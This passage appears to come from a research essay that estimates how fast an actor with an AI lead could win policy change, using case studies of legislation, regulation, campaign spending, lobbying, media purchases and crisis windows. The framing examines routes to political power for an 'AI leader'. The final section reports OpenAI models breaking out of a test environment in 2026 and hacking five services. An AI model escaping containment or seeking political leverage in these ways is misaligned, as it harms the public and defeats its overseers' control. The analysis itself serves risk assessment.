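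Extra veto players do not always make change harder. In the example, removing the player at 5 would not end the deadlock, because any policy that suits both the player at 2 and the player at 8 also suits someone between them. Politicians can also sometimes avoid a veto. When President Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from France's right-wing government, its majority in parliament introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block. In 1987, European governments gave up their individual vetoes on many subjects by replacing unanimity with qualified majority voting. The European Union completed its single market within five years.

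Veto player theory predicts whether a policy can change and how far, but not how many months the change takes. Most of the evidence is about how many laws pass. Tsebelis found that across 16 European countries, governments passed fewer significant labour laws when the veto players' positions were further apart. This suggests that disagreement makes the wait for a new law longer, but even a law that everybody supports has to go through the legislative procedure.

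### How long laws, rules and treaties take

The table's California figure comes from Plural Policy's *Bill Passage Timelines in California*. Its figures for American regulations come from the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* and from a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, summarised in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).

| Decision | Time | Start and end |
|---|---|---|
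| California bills, 2007–2022 | 7.5 months (average) | introduction to passage vote |
| US regulations | 13 months (median) | first notice to final rule |
| US regulations with large economic effects | 2.5 years (average) | first listing on the official agenda to final rule |
| EU AI Act | 39 months | proposal to entry into force |
| German coalition, 2025 | 72 days | election to new government |
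| Dutch coalition, 2021–22 | 299 days | election to new government |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 13 years | start of talks to a decision to develop rules |

Most American bills never become law. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The work of the 116th Congress*, members introduced 16,601 bills and resolutions between 2019 and 2021, and only 2 percent became law. A bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced. Even popular measures can take years. Senators first proposed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip plants, in June 2020, and President Biden signed the funding in August 2022.

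Congress can also be quick. Quorum's *First 100 Days 119th Congress* describes the Laken Riley Act, which requires the government to detain certain non-citizens arrested for crimes such as burglary. President Trump signed it on 29 January 2025, 26 days after the new Congress opened. The House had passed a version the year before, so members were voting on a familiar text. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app took 50 days from introduction to signature, but Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. An AI leader could hope for similar speed only if the bill it wanted already had a text and a majority.

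The two estimates for American regulations differ partly because they start counting at different points. Cato counts from the first published notice, when an agency has often done much of the analysis, and reports that 46 percent of rules took less than a year. Public Citizen counts from the day a rule first appears on the agenda, and includes only rules with large economic effects. A few very slow rules also raise its average. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen: Rules to protect workers have experienced 'historic' delays* reports that major workplace safety rules took 12 years on average, and that a rule on silica dust took more than 19. In 16 case studies, the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that rules took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. Rules that would let an AI company into a large industry would probably be among the slower ones, but even Cato's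 median is a month longer than a twelve-month lead.

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The member states agreed their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023. ChatGPT appeared during this period, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first prohibitions applied six months later, and companies had until 2026 or 2027 to meet most of the other requirements. An actor who persuaded the Commission to propose a law would therefore gain very little from it within a year.

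Coalition talks add a delay before any legislation. Belgium took 541 days to form a government after its June 2010 election. During such talks, the outgoing ministers usually handle only routine business. But the parties also write a programme for the next several years, and afterwards each partner can normally veto departures from it. An adviser that one party's negotiators already trust could get a policy into the programme within weeks, whereas adding one later would require all the partners to agree.

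Treaties increase the number of veto players. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion in Geneva, governments agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that requires consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Gaining more supporters therefore could not secure binding rules while the opponents maintained their position.

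Supporters of a treaty can avoid such a veto by negotiating elsewhere. After talks under the same convention failed to ban landmines, Canada invited willing countries to a separate process in October 1996, and they signed a treaty 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. An AI leader could copy this method if it needed only willing partners, but it could not bind its main rival this way.

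### Measuring how constrained a government is

Witold Henisz, a management scholar, created an index based on counting veto players. In *POLCON_2005 Codebook*, Henisz (2015) describes it as a measure of how much a change in one actor's preferences can change government policy. A score of 0 means the executive faces no constraint, and higher scores mean policy is harder to change.

To calculate the score for an executive and one legislative chamber, Henisz places their ideal policies and the status quo at random on a line. The three points can fall in six orders, all equally likely. In two of them the status quo lies between the players, nothing can pass, and the constraint is 1. In the other four both players want to move the same way, the policies they would both accept cover about half the line, and the constraint is 1/2. The average is

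(1 + 1 + 4 × 1/2) / 6 = 2/3.

A second chamber raises the score to 4/5. A country without an effective legislature scores 0.

Henisz then adjusts the legislature's score for its party makeup. Let *F* be the chance that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties. If the executive's party controls the legislature, Henisz multiplies the score by *F*, so a large and united majority lowers the constraint. If opponents control it, the multiplier is 1 − *F*, because a divided opposition is easier to manage. If there are two chambers, Henisz averages their multipliers.

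The index barely changes when an American president loses Congress by a narrow margin. By these formulas, the United States scored about 0.40 before the November 2026 midterms, when Republicans held both chambers, and will score about 0.41 when Democrats hold both, because *F* and 1 − *F* are both close to one half when two parties are nearly equal. Britain scores about 0.37 on the seats won in 2024, if the House of Lords counts as having no veto, although a British government with a large majority passes its bills far more easily than an American president does. Henisz also leaves out courts, control of the agenda, the military and informal institutions.

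The index is better at separating countries with an effective legislature from those without one. Where the score is low, policy can change whenever the ruler's preferences do, so investors have less reason to trust it. Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, found that the measure had a statistically and economically significant effect on growth rates. In a country with a low score, an AI leader could change policy quickly by persuading the ruler, but a rival could reverse the change the same way.

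### Do autocracies move faster?

China scores 0 on Henisz's index because its legislature does not block its leaders, but many of its laws still pass slowly. Political scientist Rory Truex found that 48 percent of Chinese laws miss the period set for them in legislative plans, and about 12 percent take more than ten years. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Authoritarian gridlock* (2018) attributes the differences in timing to divisions within the ruling coalition and to sudden public attention. For example, the Communist Party announced in 2013 that it would take the unpopular step of raising the retirement age, but the legislature did not do so until 2024.

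When China's leaders agree, the same system can move quickly. The commerce ministry published a draft law on foreign investment in January 2015 and then shelved it. The legislature passed a new version in March 2019 after about three months of deliberation. Chinese leaders can also act through decrees and party instructions, so legislative delays make the whole system look slower than it is.

China's new controls on AI exports combine an immediate registration requirement with a slower decision on bans and restrictions. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They invited public comments until 15 November, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), but required exporters to register from the first day. The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (2026)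 applies this requirement even to exports already under way. The state could therefore see within a day what companies were sending abroad, but the bans and restrictions were still in draft when the comment period closed.

In an earlier case, Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, a developer of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that several Chinese ministries opened an investigation less than two weeks after the deal became public. The state planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was over. An autocracy with strong motives and few formal obstacles thus took about four months to prohibit one purchase and about eight to end it. Eight months would fit within a twelve-month lead but not a six-month one.

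Part of the delay in China comes after the decision. Xue and Zhao (2018), in *Truncated Decision Making and Deliberative Implementation*, argue that Chinese leaders respond to serious problems by cutting the decision stage short and then deliberating while they carry the policy out. This speeds up the decision but can slow implementation. A persuader that counted only the days until an announcement would expect change sooner than it came.

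Autocrats also depend on people who have no formal veto. Security services can stop protecting a ruler, party elites can organise opposition, and officials can carry out orders slowly or falsely report success. In October 2021 China's legislature authorised trials of a property tax, which would have cost many home-owning officials money. Five months later the finance ministry said conditions were not right for expanding the trials that year, and outsiders could not easily tell who had objected.

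That secrecy makes it hard to follow the advice to persuade the blocking player. Americans can look up which senators oppose a bill, but in an autocracy the obstacle may be a general or a provincial party secretary who has never stated a view. The access lag is also often longer, since few people can reach the ruler, and a foreign AI company is unlikely to be among them. An autocracy offers the faster route mainly to an actor that already has the ruler's confidence and wants something the ruler's supporters can tolerate.

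### Which delays could AI shorten?

AI can speed up research, drafting, translation and cost-benefit analysis. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write and amend laws, and expected this to make law-making 70 percent faster. A speedup that large is more plausible in a state with few veto players, where preparing the text is a larger share of the work. In democracies, more of the delay comes from notice periods, hearings, lawsuits and bargaining.

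The table divides a hypothetical American regulation into steps. The steps take 30 months in total, the average for rules with large economic effects. The last column assumes AI makes analysis and drafting ten times as fast.

| Step | Months now | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and drafting | 13 | 1.3 |
| White House review of the proposal | 3 | 3 |
| Public comments | 2 | 2 |
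| Answering comments and writing the final rule | 7 | 0.7 |
| White House review of the final rule | 3 | 3 |
| Waiting period before the rule takes effect | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 12 |

The tenfold improvement saves 18 months, but the rule still takes a year. Making the AI a hundred times as fast would save less than two months more. Some of the remaining time can be shortened, since the White House can finish a review in days if it wants the rule. The comment and waiting periods are harder to shorten. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for comments, and major rules face a 60-day wait before they can take effect, as the GAO explains. Together these periods can last longer than a three-month lead. Agencies can sometimes use interim rules to skip the usual notice, and legislatures can pass emergency laws, but both need a justification that an ordinary policy lacks.

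More steps also mean more delay that faster drafting cannot remove. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules took 4.4 years on average when the agency first asked for views on whether to write a rule, and 4.7 years when small-business studies were also needed. The steps may not cause the delay, because agencies may use those steps for rules that are already difficult.

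Opponents can also use AI to produce comments easily, and an agency must answer the serious points in the comments it receives. When American regulators proposed repealing net neutrality rules in 2017, they received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Better AI might help an agency sort the comments, but it would also help opponents write more comments that the agency must answer.

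Lawsuits can undo a rule after an agency adopts it. The US Federal Trade Commission proposed a ban on most non-compete clauses in employment contracts in January 2023 and adopted it in April 2024. A federal judge blocked it that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect. AI could write both sides' legal arguments in minutes, but the judge would still set the timetable for the case.

Faster text production would have helped the AI Act most after the December 2023 deal. Between then and publication the following July, lawyers and translators had to check the wording in all the EU's official languages, and formal votes had to be held. Most of the preceding 32 months went into reaching agreement. An AI might have shortened that stage by finding a compromise earlier, but only if the governments and parties wanted one. If a veto player benefits from the status quo, it gains from every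 month of delay and has no reason to accept even a good compromise sooner unless someone offers it a concession.

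## How quickly does money buy political influence?

A veto player may want a concession before it agrees to a change, and an AI company has plenty of money to offer. American law forbids paying a politician for a vote, but rich people can legally pay for election advertising, hire lobbyists or buy a television network.

### From shares to cash

AI fortunes consist mostly of shares, which their owners cannot always sell quickly. The founder of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale to investors, perhaps once or twice a year. After a stock market listing, agreements with the banks typically bar insiders from selling for up to six months. A Californian founder who paid almost nothing for the shares owes about 37 percent of the proceeds in tax, so must sell about $160 million of shares to raise $100 million in cash. Borrowing against the shares avoids the sale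 and the tax, and banks can arrange it in weeks, but they lend only part of the shares' value because the price may fall.

These delays hardly matter for people who are already very rich, because political spending is small compared with their fortunes. Elon Musk, who owns large stakes in Tesla and SpaceX, gave $486 million in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). That was about 0.05 percent of his wealth, which ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) put at around $1 trillion, depending on share prices. In September 2026 he gave one committee $75 million and, two weeks later, another $83 million. The delays matter more for wealth that an AI lead has just created. A founder whose company lists its shares at the start of a six-month lead might not be free to sell until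 the lead is ending.

### The crypto industry and the stablecoin law

A super PAC is an American committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, gets most of its money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political spending by technology companies. Its first campaign ended with the passage of the law the industry wanted, the GENIUS Act of July 2025. The act allows companies to issue stablecoins, digital tokens with a fixed value in dollars, if they hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens.

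| Date | Event | Months since registration |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Fairshake registers | 0 |
| September 2023 | It pays for advertisements for a friendly congressman | 6 |
| December 2023 | It announces commitments of $78 million | 9 |
| March 2024 | Katie Porter, whom it opposed, loses a Senate primary in California | 11 |
| November 2024 | Its allies win seats in Congress | 19 |
| July 2025 | President Trump signs the GENIUS Act | 28 |
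| January 2027 | Latest date for the act to take effect | 46 |

The early spending was not especially shrewd. Its largest recipient, Congressman Patrick McHenry, then announced that he would not run again (Weiss, 2023, *Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz, Circle among heavyweight donors committing $78 million*). The campaign against Porter was much bigger, at $10 million according to Blockworks. In all, Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $139 million on the 2024 elections and helped elect as many as 53 friendly lawmakers, by Cryptonewz's (2025) count.

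The whole process took more than twice as long as a twelve-month AI lead. Congress took only five and a half months, from the bill's introduction in February 2025 to Trump's signature. Much of the rest was spent raising money and waiting for an election. Since Fairshake spent nearly all its money in 2024, a committee that started in January of that year might have achieved the same result in about 18 months.

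Fairshake was also lucky that some politicians had other reasons to support crypto. A House committee had approved a stablecoin bill in July 2023, before the advertisements began. Trump courted crypto voters in 2024, and his family's crypto company launched a stablecoin in March 2025. The money probably mattered most among Democrats in the Senate, where the bill needed 60 votes and Republicans had 53 seats. Eighteen Democrats supported it in June 2025. They had seen Fairshake spend about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and critic of the industry, who lost his seat.

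The industry's first success did not give it lasting control of the Senate. In July 2025, during the week the House was voting on crypto legislation, Fairshake announced that it had $141 million ready for the midterms (CryptoSlate, *Fairshake secures $141M to champion pro-crypto candidates*). Fourteen months later, senators voted 49–50 on whether to take up the industry's next bill, a broader law on crypto markets called the Clarity Act, which needed 60 votes (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). A handful of Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing it (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026).

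In November 2026 Brown won a Senate seat again, although the industry had spent $64 million to stop him. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent in the 2026 elections went on candidates who lost.

### The AI industry's first big election

The AI industry copied Fairshake's method, with some of the same donors. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, started some months later to campaign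 for stronger safeguards. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

The table shows some of their contests, with the sums from Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

| Race | Money from AI committees | Result |
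|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th House district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future), about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future's Republican arm and a committee that supports data centres) | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th House district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Leading the Future), $857,000 for Scott Singer (Public First) | Moskowitz won |
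| Montana's 1st House district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Public First) | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, so his defeat gave other politicians reason to fear that regulating AI could lose them an election. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent $8.1 million without getting a friendlier candidate. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the losing side.

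After the primaries, the AI committees had plenty of money but few useful ways to spend it. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which over 75 percent of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future still had $34 million eight days before the vote, and Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone on contested general-election races. Democrats won Congress, helped by voters' anger about data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Crypto and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

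Fifteen months after its launch, Leading the Future was still asking for national AI rules. It came closest to getting them in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order repealed no state law. Trump signed it before the first primary of 2026, so his advisers probably influenced it more than campaign spending did.

### Elon Musk buys access and loses it

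Musk gained access to Trump much faster than Fairshake changed the law. He had made only modest political donations before the 2024 election, according to Fortune (2024). According to Axios' *How Trump and Musk went from bromance to bitter dispute* (2025), Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, minutes after a gunman shot at Trump. In August, Musk suggested that Trump set up a commission on government efficiency and appoint him to it. On 12 November, a week after the election, Trump announced that Musk would help lead one.

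Musk gained political influence in four months, which would fit within a six-month AI lead. He spent more than $290 million, and Wright and Leeds-Matthews, in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, credit the money with helping him get unprecedented access. But Musk was also famous, owned a large social network and started when the election was less than four months away. If Trump had lost, the money would not have bought Musk any access to the White House.

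Musk lost his access even faster. He confirmed on 28 May 2025 that he was leaving the government, and Trump gave him a warm send-off on 30 May. Musk attacked Trump's spending bill on 3 June, and by 5 June the two were insulting each other in public. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts and subsidies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Tesla's shares fell 14 percent that day, and Tesla and SpaceX had received over $6 billion from the federal government in 2024. Musk replied that Trump would have lost the election without him. That may be true, but Musk could not take back the money he had already spent, and Trump still controlled the contracts.

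A donor therefore loses bargaining power after the vote unless the politician expects to need more money. Trump and Musk had reconciled by October 2026, when Trump presented Musk with the National Medal of Science. By then, Musk was again the largest known donor to Trump's party.

### Did the money cause the results?

Donors often support candidates who would win anyway, so their win rate overstates their influence. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Donors also support people who already agree with them. McHenry was friendly to crypto before Fairshake paid for any advertisements, so his later votes would be weak evidence of what the advertisements achieved.

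The bias can also make money look less effective than it is, because big donors often spend heavily on races they fear losing. Musk spent more than $200 million to help Ken Paxton win a Senate seat in Texas, and Paxton lost by about ten points. Nobody knows how much worse he would have done without it. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) includes an interview with Logan Phillips, a forecaster who has long found outside spending a poor predictor of results. Donations from individuals predict them better, although this may be because popular candidates attract more donors.

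One experiment avoids both problems for access, though not for votes. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. Money can therefore shorten the access lag to the few weeks it takes to arrange a meeting. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any decisions.

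Lists of races won and lost also leave out the effect of threats. If a senator changes position because a committee has $141 million in the bank, the committee may never need to spend money on advertisements against that senator. White thinks much of the crypto committees' power in Congress came from fear of such spending, and that their losses in November have reduced it.

### Lobbying

A company can hire a lobbying firm at any point in the election cycle and have it contact officials the next day, since American law allows 45 days to register. Many lobbyists used to work for the politicians they now approach, so a client can pay for trust that took years to build. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying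 for the connection as well as for expertise.

Getting a meeting falls far short of changing policy, however. The most thorough study of what lobbying achieves is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues. Studies of famous political fights overstate how often policy changes, because fights become famous when it does. To avoid this bias, the researchers drew lobbyists at random from official disclosure records and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. This gave 98 issues, from obscure to very prominent. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues over four years, from 1999 to 2002.

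In about 60 percent of cases, the policy had not changed at all after four years. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. If changes arrived at a steady rate, the chance of one within *m* months would be

1 − 0.6^(*m*/48),

which is 3 percent for a three-month lead, 6 percent for a six-month lead and 12 percent for a twelve-month lead. Even these low figures flatter the lobbyists, because they include changes that one side had been trying to prevent. A superhuman lobbyist might do better, but it would face the same committees and calendar.

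Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. Money may still be useful, because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, so spending tended to balance out. Existing policy also reflected earlier lobbying victories, and the rich could win simply by keeping it. Keeping existing policy is little help to an AI company that wants a law overriding those of fifty states, or control of something the government owns.

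### Media ownership

A new owner can change what a television station broadcasts within months. In April 2017 Sinclair, an American broadcaster with conservative owners, agreed to buy a group of local stations, and it took them over that September. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, compared transcripts from these stations with those of other stations in the same markets, before and after the takeover. By the end of the year, the new Sinclair stations were spending about a quarter more time on national politics and less on local politics, and their coverage had moved to the right. The other stations served the same viewers but did not make these changes, so local demand does not explain the shift. The new Sinclair stations also lost a few viewers.

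To find out whether a TV channel's politics changes votes, researchers need to compare places that are alike except for the channel. They could do this with Fox News because cable companies added it at different times in different towns after it started in October 1996, often because of limits on how many channels they could carry. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared voting in more than 9,000 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained Fox News than in similar towns without it. They estimate that the channel moved about 200,000 votes across the country in 2000, when George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

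By the earlier calculation, the effect is about as large as that of open AI conversations with 2 to 3 percent of voters. A channel that people watch every evening can also renew its effect, whereas the effect of one conversation fades. But the study compares two elections four years apart, so it cannot show how soon opinions began to change. Coverage can change within a three-month lead, but there is much less reason to expect votes to change measurably by then.

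Several owners with large interests in AI have bought media companies since the start of 2025. The film company Skydance, run by David Ellison, took over Paramount and its television network CBS in August 2025. His father, Larry, who helped pay for the deal, co-founded Oracle, which supplies data centres to OpenAI. That October, Paramount bought the news site The Free Press and put its founder, Bari Weiss, in charge of CBS News. In December she held back a report about a prison in El Salvador hours before broadcast, saying it needed more work. CBS aired it four weeks later. In February 2026 Paramount agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN.

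Changes to the newsroom came quickly, but the purchase of Paramount had taken 13 months from agreement to completion, longer than any lead considered here. New owners took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, 21 months after Congress ordered its sale. They include Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI.

The quickest deal left the same person in control. In March 2025 Musk's AI company xAI bought his social network X with shares, so he didn't have to raise cash. An owner who already has a network or platform can start changing it on the first day of an AI lead.

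Buyers of broadcasters may also need political influence to complete the purchase. Skydance needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, to take over CBS. The commission approved the deal in July 2025, about three weeks after Paramount, CBS's owner, agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over a CBS interview. Paramount said the settlement had nothing to do with the sale.

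## When do crises compress decisions into days or weeks?

A crisis can shorten the decision lag from years to weeks, and occasionally to a day. In 2008 the US Congress took 18 days to approve $700 billion to rescue the banks, which is less time than agencies usually allow for public comments on a single rule. An actor with a short AI lead might hope for a crisis and use it to get a decision that would otherwise come too late.

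### Policy windows

The standard account of such moments comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed American officials and lobbyists about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three processes that run largely independently. The public and politicians come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work on proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. Elections and changes in public mood make politicians more or less willing to act. A policy window is the short period when all three are favourable and a previously blocked policy can pass.

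Suppose a car injures a pupil outside the school where the parent wanted a crossing. The councillors may vote that week, and they will choose among the schemes available to them. If the parent has a costed plan, the school will probably get its crossing. If not, it may get the speed camera that a salesman has been offering the council for two years.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that solutions may have to exist before politicians take an interest, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can develop options from scratch, and that most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Preparation also includes getting people used to an idea, which Kingdon called "softening up". Hudson, in *Policy Windows*, quotes later scholars who insist that this work start before the window opens.

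A crisis therefore shortens the time it takes to make a decision, but not the time it takes to gain access to the people making it. A few people settle the text of a law in a few days, and they turn to advisers they already know. A newcomer who needs three months to get a meeting and win some trust will be too late to influence the vote.

Scholars disagree about how much credit advocates deserve for policy change. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues describe them as necessary to bring problem, proposal and politics together. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* cites Kingdon's comparison of them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", which suggests that circumstances matter more than skill. Both views can be true, since an opportunity is no use to advocates who lack the skill to take it. But the holder of a six-month AI lead can improve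 its skill much more easily than it can make an opportunity come sooner.

### Germany in 1933

Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis, when the parliament building burned on the night of 27 February 1933. The next day President Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, allowed detention without trial, and let the national government take over the powers of the German states.

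Hindenburg was the only person outside the cabinet who could block the decree. The constitution let parliament revoke emergency decrees, but Hindenburg had dissolved parliament on 1 February at Hitler's request. Officials could also copy from earlier decrees, because previous governments had ruled by emergency decree for years. The police began arresting Communists that night from lists they already had.

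The Enabling Act took longer, because it needed two-thirds of parliament. The election of 5 March gave the Nazis and their allies only a narrow majority. The government kept out all 81 Communist deputies, and 26 Social Democrats were under arrest, in hiding or otherwise absent. Hitler won over the Catholic Centre Party with promises about the Church's rights, which he later broke. On 23 March, with storm troopers in the hall, the deputies voted 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The 444 votes were more than two-thirds of all 647 seats, so the act would have passed even if every missing deputy had voted against it. Winning over the Centre Party mattered at least as much as shutting out the Communists.

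The whole sequence took 24 days, well within a three-month lead. But the fire let Hitler expand authority he already had. By then he had spent more than a decade building a party and had become head of government, and his colleague Hermann Göring controlled the police of Germany's largest state.

### Three American emergency laws

| Step | Patriot Act | Bank rescue | Pandemic relief act |
|---|---|---|---|
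| Trigger | attacks of 11 September 2001 | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | WHO declares a pandemic, 11 March 2020 |
| First full proposal | day 8 | day 5 | day 8 |
| Defeat or delay | none in a floor vote | House rejects it, day 14 | Senate blocks it, days 11 and 12 |
| Signature | day 45 | day 18 | day 16 |

In each case the crisis left all three American veto players in place but changed what they would accept.

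The Patriot Act widened the government's surveillance powers. The Justice Department could send Congress a draft within eight days of the September 11 attacks partly because it had wanted many of the powers for years. In 1996, for example, Congress had refused to make it easier for investigators to wiretap a suspect who switched phones. In October 2001 a House committee unanimously approved a more cautious version, but the House leadership replaced it overnight with one closer to the Senate's. Sceptics won an expiry date for some of the powers. The House passed the final bill 357–66 and the Senate passed it 98–1.

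In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Treasury officials wrote a plan called "Break the Glass" for buying bad mortgage assets or taking stakes in banks. Their request to Congress that September was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected a longer version by 228 to 205 on 29 September, and the Dow Jones share index fell 7 percent that day. The Senate then added more than $100 billion in tax breaks and a higher limit on insured bank deposits. Four days after the defeat, the House passed the new bill with 58 more votes than the first version had received. Some members had been swayed by the market's fall and others by the added provisions, so the vote does not show how much either would have achieved alone.

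The pandemic relief act, worth about $2.2 trillion, reused existing programmes. It sent out tax rebates as Congress had done in 2001 and 2008, added $600 a week to state unemployment benefits, and lent to small firms through an agency that already guaranteed such loans. Senate Democrats blocked debate twice and won more money for hospitals and closer supervision of loans to large companies before the Senate passed the bill 96–0. Because many programmes were already in place, the first rebates reached bank accounts about two weeks after the president signed the act, which is very fast for such a large law.

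The table makes these decisions look somewhat faster than they were. The United States confirmed its first Covid case in January 2020, more than two months before the relief act, and banks had been in trouble since the summer of 2007. Decisions speed up when politicians accept that they must act, so an adviser who sees a problem early may still have to wait.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

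South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to take emergency powers without a crisis that others recognised. On the night of 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on television, blaming "anti-state forces" and an opposition that had cut his budget and impeached his officials. His defence minister had already prepared a decree banning all political activity, including parliament's.

| Event | Time after the declaration |
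|---|---|
| Parliament votes 190–0 to end martial law | about 2.5 hours |
| Yoon lifts it | about 6 hours |
| First attempt to impeach him fails | 4 days |
| Parliament impeaches him, 204–85 | 11 days |
| Constitutional Court removes him | 122 days |
| Voters elect Lee Jae-myung president | 182 days |

The South Korean constitution obliges a president to end martial law if a majority of parliament asks. Yoon sent troops to the parliament building, but they did not stop members from getting in, some of them over the fence. Unlike Hitler, who obtained his decree when there was no sitting parliament, Yoon faced one across the city, whose members were watching his announcement on their phones.

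Impeachment needed votes from 200 of the 300 members, and the opposition had 192. Most of Yoon's party walked out of the first vote, which left the motion five votes short. A week later, at least 12 of his own party's members voted to impeach him. The crisis Yoon had created gave his opponents an opportunity, and it took exactly six months to put one of them in office. They did not have to design a procedure, because South Korea had used the same one to remove a president in 2017.

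### AI incidents in 2026

AI companies can respond to a crisis faster than a parliament can. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It later put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

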